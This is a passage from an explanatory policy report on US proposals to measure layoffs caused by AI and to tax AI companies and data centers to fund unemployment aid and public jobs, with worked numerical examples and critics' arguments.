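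Section 204 would not require employers to send the federal Labor Department a copy of their notices, so someone would have to gather notices from every state to produce a national total. The section also mentions only mass layoffs, while the WARN Act treats the closing of a site, or of a whole department within a site, as a separate event. Read literally, the bill would let a company replace an entire call center with AI, close it and never mention AI in the notice, though Congress could fix this with a few words.

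Most of the bill is about statistics. Within a year, the government would have to add or improve questions about AI in five federal surveys, including the household survey that produces the unemployment rate. AI developers and employers could volunteer anonymous data on how people use AI at work, and officials could not use that data against them in regulatory or antitrust cases. The Labor Department would set up a research hub and could hire up to 20 temporary experts.

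The department would also arrange forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years. Each forecast would normally be a range, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible. A range of 300,000 to 360,000 for paralegals, for example, would mean the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that the true number will fall inside it. The department would later score the forecasts for accuracy, publish the scores and compare them with the scores of simpler methods, such as extending past trends. If a forecaster's ranges contained the true number only 30 percent of the time over many forecasts, the scores would show that the forecaster was overconfident.

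The bill's first two titles, which cover everything except the forecasts, authorise $22 million through 2030. That would be enough to pay only about 1,060 unemployed people $800 a week for 26 weeks.

### One layoff with three causes

Suppose a listed company has 500 people at a customer support center. Sales fall, so customers send a tenth fewer enquiries. The company buys an AI system that can handle a fifth of all enquiries, and it moves a sixth of the remaining work abroad. It now needs 300 people:

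500 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 5/6 = 300

If an employer lays off 200 workers, the number it should attribute to AI depends on how it does the calculation and on what it would have done without the software.

| Method or assumption | Jobs lost to AI | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Count what AI would have cut with no other change | 100 | 50% |
| Count the causes in order: sales, then AI, then the move abroad | 90 | 45% |
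| Count only the layoffs that AI added to those from the other two causes | 75 | 38% |
| Assume that the move abroad was possible only because of AI translation | 150 | 75% |
| Assume that without AI the company would have sent the same work abroad | 0 | 0% |

A manager could defend any of these answers. The first three differ because a fifth of the original 500 jobs is 100, while a fifth of the 375 left after the other two changes is 75. The last two depend on what the company would have done without AI, which may not be in its records.

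Under the Clarity Act, the company would have to count individuals whose layoffs were substantially due to AI taking over their own work. But all 200 people answered enquiries from the same queue, so nobody can tell which of them AI replaced. The company could report 200 because AI played a part in every dismissal, 90 as its best estimate of AI's share, or zero on the view that no layoff was mainly due to AI. It probably could not report 150, because the work that moved abroad still needs people. The Labor Department would add this company's figure to those from companies that had interpreted the wording differently.

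The PREPARE Act handles mixed causes better. The 200 layoffs are 40 percent of the site's workforce, enough to require a notice. AI would probably count as a substantial factor, so the company would describe its support software and estimate the share of layoffs caused by AI at perhaps 45 percent, though 38 or 50 percent could also be a good-faith estimate. Readers of the notice would learn that AI was important but did not cause most of the layoffs.

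However, an employer would have to mention AI only if it was a substantial factor. If a notice did not mention AI, nobody could tell whether the company had ruled it out or had never considered it. At a site of 700 people, the same 200 layoffs would fall below the WARN Act's one-third threshold and need no notice.

Rogers, who directs a business research center at Indiana University, asked a Senate hearing for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). A standard method would help a lot. If the Labor Department told every employer to count only the layoffs that AI added, the support center would report 75 unless the company believed that AI had also changed its plans to move work abroad. Employers would still have to guess whether AI had changed such plans, though, and GovAI questions whether anyone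 can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

Better notices would also not settle who should receive the transition wages in Wyden's bill. A notice that attributed 45 percent of 200 layoffs to AI would not show which 90 workers had lost their jobs to it.

### New York received no reports of AI layoffs

New York State already asks employers about automation when they file layoff notices. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more information from these employers, and in March the department added a question to the form. The National Law Review describes it as a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

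In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers. None gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. On 3 December 2026, Giella also reported that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" the change. The form was 20 months old by then, so her statement may not cover notices filed after the first year.

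Employers cite AI much more often in public. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, US employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. In the same months of 2026, they cited it for 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. These totals are not directly comparable with New York's, which covers one state and only layoffs large enough to require a notice. Even so, it would be surprising if AI had contributed to none of the 750.

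The National Law Review offers two possible explanations: AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or businesses are not reporting it. Some underreporting seems likely, because New York employers should tick the box even if technology only "contributed" to the layoffs. The federal bills would require AI to be a substantial cause or factor. In the support center example, an employer answering truthfully in New York would almost certainly mention the software.

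Besides fearing bad publicity, employers may not know which layoffs count as AI-related. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" unless employers get clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors, though. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* noted when Hochul announced the plan that executives and investors generally expect AI to raise profits. A company with falling sales may look better if it attributes layoffs to new technology. The support center's owner could tell shareholders that AI had allowed it to cut 200 jobs, and tell the Labor Department that none of the cuts was substantially due to AI. The Challenger count could therefore be too high, while New York's count of zero is probably too low.

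The PREPARE Act would fix some of New York's problems by giving employers official guidance and letting them report a percentage instead of a yes or no. But employers would still have little to lose by leaving AI out of their reports. The Clarity Act would repeat more of New York's mistakes, with a vague test and no penalty. If Congress later taxed or charged companies for AI layoffs, employers would have even more reason to report none.

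Two other states will soon provide more evidence. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring layoff notices to address AI and other technological change. California will require a similar disclosure from July 2027 and publish a summary every quarter. Both states made disclosure a legal requirement, whereas New York only added a question to a form. California did not change the penalties in its notice law, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so its results will show whether a firmer legal duty is enough to get better answers.

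### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Even if employers reported AI layoffs honestly, layoff notices would miss much of what AI might do to employment. Molly Kinder, who co-chairs a New York commission on the future of work, expects that offices could eliminate jobs one or two at a time, unlike a factory that closes all at once (LaMantia, 2026, *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*). At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said current data on young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs.

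The two bills would treat such cases very differently. The table assumes that AI is clearly the main cause in each one.

| What the employer does | Clarity Act | PREPARE Act notice |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company lays off 200 of 500 people at one site | Counts them | Mentions AI |
| A listed company lays off two people in each of 100 offices | Counts them | No notice |
| A listed company leaves 50 jobs empty when people quit | Counts them as unfilled jobs | No notice |
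| A listed company cancels plans for 50 new trainee jobs | Does not count them | No notice |
| A private company lays off 60 of 150 people at one site | Counts them only if the department includes the company | Mentions AI |

The Clarity Act's main advantage is that it counts unfilled jobs. If a bank promoted 30 junior analysts and used AI instead of replacing them, nobody would lose a job, but the bank would still have to report 30 unfilled positions. However, the count only includes jobs that someone held in the previous quarter. If an analyst left in February and the bank decided in September not to replace them, the job would not be counted. Neither would any new position that a growing company decided not to create.

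Outsourcing creates another gap. If a retailer replaced an outside call center with AI, the call center's owner would lay off the staff. The owner might tell the Labor Department only that it had lost a client, and the retailer would have no layoffs to report.

New York's legislature has passed a bill that would fill some of these gaps. Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report once a year on workers displaced by AI, reduced hours, new jobs and positions left unfilled, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it. The data on reduced hours, which the Clarity Act does not specifically request, would cover cases such as a company using AI to cut 40 people from full-time to half-time work without laying anyone off.

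### Employers' objections and other ways to count

Employers mainly complain about having to do more paperwork for an uncertain purpose. When Hochul proposed New York's question, two lawyers at Littler, a firm that represents employers, wrote that the state's notices were "getting longer (again)". Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, also noted the lack of guidance on what employers would have to disclose and how the state would use it. National companies could soon face a different question in each state. Goldfarb, who runs a human resources firm, wants a national standard.

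The federal bills already partly address these concerns. Under the Clarity Act, companies could answer through an existing government survey, and the requirements for private companies would have to suit their size. The PREPARE Act would protect good-faith estimates. Before the layoff statements began, the Labor Department would also have to ask the public how to design them and hold a workshop for experts who disagree about AI's effects on jobs. These provisions would reduce the burden, but protecting good-faith estimates would also make careless answers harder to challenge.

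The sponsors want to act despite these problems because they consider current figures worse. Banks told the hearing that existing statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing", or which jobs will grow and shrink. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the PREPARE Act for similar reasons, as MacKenzie explained in *ARI Endorses Sen. Banks’ AI and Jobs Bill*. A poor estimate could still be useful if employers made it the same way every quarter, because a sharp rise would be a warning even if the level was wrong. But employers would also have to stay equally willing to admit AI's role, and New York's experience gives little reason to expect that.

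Palagashvili suggested a method that does not depend on employers' explanations. The government could ask businesses whether they use AI, then link their answers to records of whom they hire and what they pay. If support centers with AI cut staff by 20 percent while similar ones without it cut 8 percent, AI might account for the 12-point difference. Researchers would still have to check that the two groups were similar, since struggling companies might be quicker to buy AI. But the comparison would capture hiring freezes, and a company could not hide job cuts by choosing a different reason on a form.

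She also wants employers to include occupations in the wage records they already file. Pay records alone can show that an insurer has 300 fewer employees, but not that all 300 were claims handlers. The PREPARE Act would allow small trials with states of records that include occupations, as part of a project to track how workers move between occupations. The occupation data could be more valuable than the layoff statements.

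All of these measures would take time. If the PREPARE Act became law on 1 January 2027, employers would not have to add AI statements to their notices until January 2028, and the first data on moves between occupations could come as late as July 2028. The first employment forecasts might not appear until early 2028, so nobody could check the two-year forecasts before 2030. If the Clarity Act became law on the same date, its first figures would be due sooner, by the end of May 2027.

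Congress could provide other help while it waits for the data. GovAI warns that Congress could waste money by overreacting or leave workers without support by preparing too little. It recommends both better measurement and stronger unemployment insurance.

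## Taxing AI to pay for aid and jobs

Several Democrats want AI companies to pay for better unemployment benefits and public jobs. They argue that these companies profit when software takes over paid work, while laid-off workers, their towns and the government bear the costs. Wyden would tax data centers, where AI runs. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would tax digital advertising, the use of AI and unusually high profits. Representative Greg Casar of Texas would tax AI services and spend the money on creating jobs.

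Supporters also think the present tax system is badly prepared for AI. Ramzanali (2026) explains in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Five profitable companies that supply or distribute AI, including Microsoft and Alphabet, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of federal revenue.

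Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns $80,000 a year with AI software that costs the same. The employee and the company together paid $12,240 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and the employee also paid income tax. The software's maker pays corporate income tax only if it makes a profit. The Treasury would still tax the maker's staff and suppliers, but it could easily collect less overall.

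Ramzanali cites a poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 69 percent of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI. The question included a promise to spend the money on workers, so support for the tax alone may be lower.

| | Wyden's data center package | Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act |
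|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Data center operators | The largest technology companies | Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models |
| Tax base | Receipts from data centers; loss of several tax breaks | Digital advertising revenue, AI use and excess profits | Token value or AI service revenue |
| Use of the money | Aid to workers and communities, with details undecided | Higher unemployment benefits, paid service jobs, small businesses | Public jobs and training |
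| Named sponsors | Wyden | Kelly | Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs |
| Stage in autumn 2026 | Draft | Introduced in the Senate | In House committees |

All five sponsors are Democrats. None of these plans is bipartisan, unlike the Clarity and PREPARE acts.

### Wyden's data center package

Wyden set out his plan on 6 August 2026 in a white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. The plan would end tax breaks for new data centers and introduce an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular activity. The staff argue that data centers no longer need tax breaks because the largest cloud and AI companies, known as hyperscalers, will spend roughly $700 billion on them this year.

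The white paper would exclude new data centers from three tax breaks:

- **Bonus depreciation**, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it.
- **Opportunity zones**, which give investors tax relief for putting money into poor areas. The staff say data centers create few lasting jobs there.
- **Real estate investment trusts**, property companies that can avoid corporate income tax on rents that they pass on to shareholders.

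Bonus depreciation is worth less than it sounds because it only lets a company take a deduction sooner. A profitable company that buys $100 million of servers can deduct the full amount at once and save $21 million at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would still save $21 million, but at $4.2 million a year. At 5 percent interest, that delay would cost it about $1.9 million.

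The excise tax would therefore have to provide most of the lasting revenue. Data center operators would pay a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts, or total sales before costs. The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler. All but the largest companies would also get relief for older equipment. If 20 percent of a data center's assets dated from before 2024, for example, its tax would fall by 20 percent.

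A hyperscaler could avoid a tax on sales by running its own AI in its own data center. It does not charge itself rent, so the data center may have no receipts. The staff would address this by calculating a minimum from the cost of the buildings and equipment, the annual running costs and a profit margin. The company would pay tax on its actual receipts or on this minimum, whichever was higher.

Take a hyperscaler that spends $10 billion on a data center, uses most of it for its own AI and rents out the rest for $500 million a year. The white paper leaves the exact formula open, but suppose that it counts a fifth of the building cost each year, $1 billion of running costs and a 20 percent margin:

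- Minimum receipts: ($2 billion + $1 billion) × 1.2 = $3.6 billion
- Tax at an assumed rate of 3 percent: $108 million

Without the minimum, the company would owe only $15 million. The white paper suggests applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also cover any data center that sells more than half its services to a customer with data center bills of at least $2 billion a year. Data centers in space would owe the tax on services to US customers.

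Wyden turned the white paper into draft legislation on 23 October. By then he also wanted to deny research and development tax credits to data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee. The announcement does not give the excise tax's rate or estimate how much it would raise.

It also describes no legal link between the tax and Wyden's unemployment bill. The headline presents the excise tax as a way "to Fund Worker Assistance", but Wyden released it as a separate draft, and none of the unemployment bill's five titles deals with data centers. Congress could pass either one without the other. In August the committee's Democratic staff were still asking the public how to use the revenue. Wyden thought helping people harmed by AI's economic effects should be "a priority", which allows for other uses.

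Even if Congress reserved the money for unemployment benefits, employers in states like Florida would still pay for longer and higher regular benefits through the state payroll tax, unless Congress sent some of the data center revenue to the states.

A low single-digit tax would also probably pay for only part of Wyden's programme, even though the jobseeker allowance would cost less than its maximum of about $74 billion a year, at $250 a week. A 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of taxable receipts, so data center operators would need nearly $2.5 trillion in taxable receipts to cover that maximum.

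Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the committee that it supported the excise tax and suggested adding another on data centers' energy use. Under its proposal, an operator could pay less if it reduced electricity rates for nearby households.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. Unlike Wyden, he put the taxes and the aid in the same bill. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council that includes experts from labor and higher education.

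Taxes on digital advertising, AI use, and AI companies' "excess profits" would finance the fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The tax on AI use would be based on the data that models generate. Roll Call reported no rates, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer its question about how much the taxes would raise.

The advertising tax could bring in money soonest, since large technology companies already earn a great deal from advertisements. But it would have little to do with jobs, since a company that sold no advertisements would owe nothing even if it replaced thousands of workers. The profits tax better fits the idea of charging the winners, but it would collect nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic until they made a profit.

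Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would pay back to the Treasury over time. It would then pay for:

- unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks, the same basic standard as in Wyden's bill
- paid service jobs that lead to careers in work that depends on human judgment, trust or physical presence
- help for entrepreneurs and small businesses

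Higher benefits alone could quickly use up the initial $30 billion. A worker who earned $1,000 a week and gets $500 in state benefits would need another $250 a week to reach 75 percent. If all 1.85 million people who were on benefits in February 2026 needed that much, the extra payments would cost about $24 billion a year. The money would last about 15 months, with nothing left for service jobs or small businesses. In a state like Florida, the fund would have to add more per person and pay for 14 more weeks.

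Advertising revenue and profits usually fall in a recession, just as more people claim benefits. Kelly's fund would need savings from good years, or another loan from the Treasury, to avoid running short.

The service jobs could help people whom unemployment insurance leaves out. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argued that the jobs could give experience to entry-level workers "being squeezed out by AI". His endorsement appears in the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The president of the Teamsters union and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, also back the bill. Shirley thinks companies that introduce AI should pay to repair the harm it does to society.

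Kelly had first suggested the fund a year earlier, when his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* described "contributions" from leading AI companies but not the three taxes in the current plan.

### Casar's tax on AI services

Casar wants to use an AI tax to hire people directly. He introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026 with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The bill would set up a Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and colleges for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, Casar compares the plan with Franklin Roosevelt's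 job programmes during the Great Depression.

A company would owe the larger of two amounts, one based on the value of the tokens its models process and the other on its revenue from AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. Tokens are the small units of data that AI models read and write. When unemployment is 5 percent or less, the rates would be 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of service revenue, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

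For a company with $10 billion of token value and $8 billion of service revenue, the calculation would be:

- Token calculation: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million
- Service calculation: 3% × $8 billion = $240 million
- Tax due: $240 million

The token calculation produces the larger amount only when token value is more than one and a half times service revenue, which could happen if a company gave away much of its AI for free. If the same company had earned only $5 billion from services, the service calculation would give $150 million, so the company would owe the $200 million from the token calculation.

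The rates would rise with U-4, a measure of unemployment that counts unemployed people plus "discouraged" workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they would not find one. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the bill's formulas raise both rates when U-4 is above 5 percent. The table shows the starting rates and what the same company would owe if the rates rose by half or doubled.

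| Rates | Token calculation | Service calculation | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3%, the bill's starting rates | $200 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| 3% and 4.5%, as an illustration | $300 million | $360 million | $360 million |
| 4% and 6%, as an illustration | $400 million | $480 million | $480 million |

The starting rates would apply now, because the ordinary unemployment rate is 4.0 percent and U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point higher.

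Rising rates would give Casar's programme more money when more people needed jobs, which Kelly's taxes would not do automatically. But a recession would also raise the rates, even if AI had caused no layoffs. U-4 would also miss some of the people most affected by weak hiring, such as a graduate who returned to college because no company was recruiting, or a parent who gave up job hunting to care for a child.

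The programme would start small. At the starting rate, the tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of AI service revenue. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to existing federal training programmes, which would leave $2.4 billion for jobs. At $50,000 a job, including overheads, that would employ 48,000 people, less than 1% of those now unemployed.

A serious rise in unemployment would require much more money. Each extra percentage point of unemployment means about 1.7 million more people out of work. Hiring a tenth of them would cost about $8.5 billion a year, so at the 3 percent rate Congress would have to tax about $283 billion of AI service revenue. Higher rates would cover part of the shortfall. The tax would take effect a year after the bill became law, so it could not quickly raise money for a crisis that had already begun.

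Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax. Casar would instead charge companies that use them to reduce workforce costs. The Treasury would then face the same problem as the Labor Department under the Clarity Act. For example, a bank might use a free model to answer customers' questions, leave 50 jobs empty over two years and say that it only wanted to improve its service.

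### A public shareholding and narrower taxes

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would take shares in AI companies instead of charging them every year. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. Sanders estimates that the resulting public fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, enough to give every American about $1,000. Laid-off workers would get the same payment as everyone else. The public would also gain voting power over company decisions. The bill has no co-sponsors, according to Roll Call.

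Mark Warner, who also wants companies to report AI layoffs, would end the bonus depreciation tax break for AI data centers unless operators build them to a high environmental standard. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), which lists him as the only sponsor, would also make operators report their electricity and water use. The bill does not create a fund for workers.

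Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would tax data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt data center that ran at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year for public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Virginia already has a similar tax of 1.1 cents, which took effect in July 2026 and will last two years. The state limits collections to $600 million a year and kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment, as Wingfield (2026) explained for the law firm Holland & Knight. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a co-sponsor of Wyden's unemployment bill, also favors taxing data centers' energy use but wants to invest the money in workers.

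### AI executives who accept a tax

Some of the people who would pay these taxes have supported similar ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the federal government could take 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models and redistribute it. According to Osmonbekov, he said this was against his economic interest but a "reasonable solution to the problem". The company with $8 billion of service revenue would owe $240 million under Amodei's tax, the same as under Casar's bill at low unemployment.

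Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its use of AI tokens. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, wants to tax tokens and robots because he thinks the tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies.

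But executives who accept these ideas in principle may still oppose a bill that enacts them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Osmonbekov's question about whether it supported the proposed taxes or public shareholdings. Altman's agreement with Sanders also doesn't specify the size of the public stake, and 2 percent would be very different from the 50 percent that Sanders wants.

### Can a tax both slow AI and pay for aid?

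Casar says his tax would save jobs as well as pay for new ones. Gordon and Patel, of the Brookings Institution, doubt that one tax can do much of both. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, they argue that a tax high enough to cut AI use sharply would also cut its own revenue, and that a tax would raise a lot of money only if companies paid it without changing their behaviour much.

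At 3 percent, Casar's tax would look more like the second kind. If AI software costs $10,000 a year and can replace an employee who costs $60,000, the tax adds at most $300 to the software's price, and the employer still saves $49,700. The tax might matter if the software cost $59,000, because an extra $1,770 would make the employee cheaper. Few companies are likely to face such a small difference in cost.

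Casar also argues that his tax would help offset a tax advantage for companies that automate jobs. Employers pay 7.65 percent in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most wages and nothing comparable on software. If a company spent the same amount on software as on wages, a 3 percent tax would offset less than half of that difference, so the tax system would still favour software.

This criticism is weaker if the tax is meant to raise money, because a company that barely notices a 3 percent tax will keep buying AI and the government will keep collecting. The two economists also object that AI companies might not end up paying the tax themselves. Many businesses use AI to produce other goods and services, so a token tax could raise prices for a hospital, a school or a small law firm.

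They also think Congress is worrying about the wrong danger. They cite a study of how AI could affect the national debt, by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. The Congressional Budget Office expects the debt to grow from 101 percent of the economy now to 175 percent by 2056. Even in the study's most optimistic case for AI, the debt would reach about 126 percent. A narrow AI tax would hardly change that. This is a fair warning against expecting too much, but Kelly and Casar want to pay for particular programmes, which a small tax can do.

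Nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive, which also makes a tax hard to design. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) modelled both possibilities and concluded that any fixed tax policy was too fragile. If AI helps workers, a tax that slows it down could hold back their wages. Casar's variable rate partly addresses this problem, because the tax would stay low while unemployment was low and Congress would not have to guess in advance how far to raise it.

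### Profits, foreign competition and unequal treatment

Wyden's tax would apply to sales even when an operator made no profit. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours simple taxes with few special rules, warn that a small tax on sales can be a very large tax on profits. The table shows how, in their example, a 4 percent tax on sales takes 40 percent of one company's profit and 200 percent of another's.

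| Receipts | Costs | Profit before the tax | Tax at 4% | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $90 million | $10 million | $4 million | 40% |
| $100 million | $98 million | $2 million | $4 million | 200% |
| $100 million | $110 million | Loss of $10 million | $4 million | Due despite the loss |

Supporters can see the last row as an advantage, because companies that spend heavily to grow can go years without paying income tax, while a tax on sales starts at once. But Wyden's tax would hurt a struggling data center business more than a very profitable one of the same size, which does not fit well with asking the winners to pay. His exemption for small local operators would protect some of the weaker companies.

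The Tax Foundation also objects to singling out one industry for worse treatment. It wants every business to be able to deduct its investment costs and then pay tax on its profits. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar complaint for the Real Estate Roundtable, which represents large property owners and investors. Wyden describes his changes as removing incentives, but the group calls them "discriminatory tax penalties" because other industries would keep the existing rules.

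The group's members have money at stake, but the group is right that bonus depreciation is a general rule. Under Wyden's plan, a retailer could still immediately deduct the full cost of $50 million of warehouse robots, but a company that bought $50 million of servers for a new data center could not. That is a strange distinction if the aim is to stop the tax code from favouring machines over people. Wyden's reasoning makes more sense as an argument about waste, since it is hard to see why the government should encourage investment that would happen anyway.

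Opportunity zones are a better target because Congress created that tax break to help poor areas, and a data center may bring such an area few permanent jobs. Some conservatives and libertarians also want less government support for the industry. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, expects companies to build data centers "without all the subsidies," which he would remove. But he opposes blocking construction because he thinks the jobs and tax revenue would go abroad.

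Lautz and colleagues share this worry about foreign competition, because neither Wyden nor Warner would tax data centers in other countries. Wyden's staff concede that foreign data centers serving US customers need more thought, including how far America's lead and non-tax barriers would keep operators in the US. A company that needs fast connections to US customers would probably stay, but training a new model is easier to move abroad because no customers are waiting for a response.

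The Tax Foundation itself estimates that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run, which suggests that ending bonus depreciation alone would do little economic damage. It did not model Wyden's excise tax, which would apply every year and could have a larger effect.

They have a stronger argument about revenue. Warner's bill would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, but most of it would arrive early:

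| Year | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in revenue | +$6.9 billion | +$6.4 billion | +$0.6 billion | −$1.1 billion |

By 2034 the government would be collecting less than under current law, because companies would be claiming deductions they now take upfront. If Congress used this money for a permanent benefit, it would need another source of revenue within a decade. The estimate ranges from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion, depending on how much investment the bill affects.

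### Defining a token

Kelly and Casar both need a way to measure AI use. A token tax could use the counts that providers already make to bill customers, but companies define tokens differently, and the same prompt can produce a different count in each model. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, point out that Congress would be taxing a measurement that the taxpayers control. They work at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that favours higher taxes on corporations and wealthy people.

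Casar avoids much of this problem by taxing the tokens' value instead of their number. If a company charges $10 for a million tokens and then changes its system so that the same work uses two million, it would probably charge $5 per million. The customer would still pay $10 and the tax would stay the same, whereas a fixed tax per token would double.

Value is harder to establish when nobody pays, because the Treasury would have to estimate what a chatbot's free answers were worth, perhaps from the price of a similar paid service. Companies would have a reason to choose the cheapest comparison. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right think tank American Action Forum, raised the basic problem in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He asked how anyone could identify one token, or "What counts as one robot?" Casar's alternative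 calculation is based on revenue, which would be more familiar for tax officials to check.

### Taxing capital more broadly

Gordon and Patel would rather improve how capital is taxed, including company profits and investors' income from shares and other assets. The ITEP authors want Congress to do at least this, and present taxes on AI itself as a possible addition. Both groups expect much of AI's financial benefit to go to investors, who often pay lower tax rates than workers. If someone's AI shares rise by $1 billion, they owe no income tax on the gain until they sell. If they keep the shares until they die, nobody ever pays income tax on that gain.

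The ITEP paper lists several remedies for Congress: taxing such gains every year for very wealthy people, limiting the use of offshore tax havens, and repealing immediate deductions for all equipment. Repealing the deductions would treat the retailer's robots and the data center's servers alike. That would answer the Real Estate Roundtable's complaint about unequal treatment, but by making the general rule less generous.

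Broader taxes would also reach companies that use AI, which may gain more from job cuts than the companies that sell it. An insurer that replaced 40 claims handlers, each paid $75,000 a year, with an AI system costing $300,000 a year would save $2.7 million a year. The comparison below assumes that the insurer keeps the whole saving as profit.

| Tax | Calculation | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's tax, paid by the AI company | 3% × $300,000 | $9,000 |
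| Corporate income tax, paid by the insurer | 21% × $2.7 million | $567,000 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes lost while the workers are unemployed | 15.3% × $3 million | $459,000 |

The existing corporate tax would bring in 63 times as much as Casar's tax. This supports the Tax Foundation's view that current taxes will capture some of AI's benefits. But the government would lose the income taxes of laid-off workers and might have to pay their unemployment benefits, so it could still be worse off.

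Many large companies also pay far less than 21 percent. Ramzanali cites an effective rate of 7.9 percent for Alphabet. At that rate, the insurer would owe about $213,000, less than half of the lost Social Security and Medicare taxes. In this example, closing the loopholes that let companies pay so little would raise much more money than a 3 percent tax on AI services would.

In a separate paper on AI policy, the Tax Foundation draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty about AI. It favours moving towards consumption taxes and reforming unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training. A consumption tax would reach AI profits when investors spent them, but unemployed people would also pay it on what they bought.

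Wyden's staff describe the data center plan, a narrow tax, as an addition to broader policies such as a higher corporate tax rate, and he has a separate bill to tax billionaires each year on gains on assets they have not sold. If the broader taxes passed, the narrow one would still collect money from AI businesses that had sales but no profits.

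## Retraining incentives and the case against a larger entitlement

The Trump administration, some members of Congress and conservative researchers would rather help workers adapt to AI than expand benefits or tax AI. They believe the best protection for a worker is a job, so they want public money to help people learn to use AI or move into other work. The conservative researchers also object to any new entitlement, meaning a programme that pays everyone who qualifies, however much that costs in total.

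A member of Congress can support both retraining and larger unemployment benefits. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsors a tax credit for AI training that a member could vote for alongside Wyden's bill. He does not present the credit as a substitute for unemployment insurance.

### A tax credit for training employees

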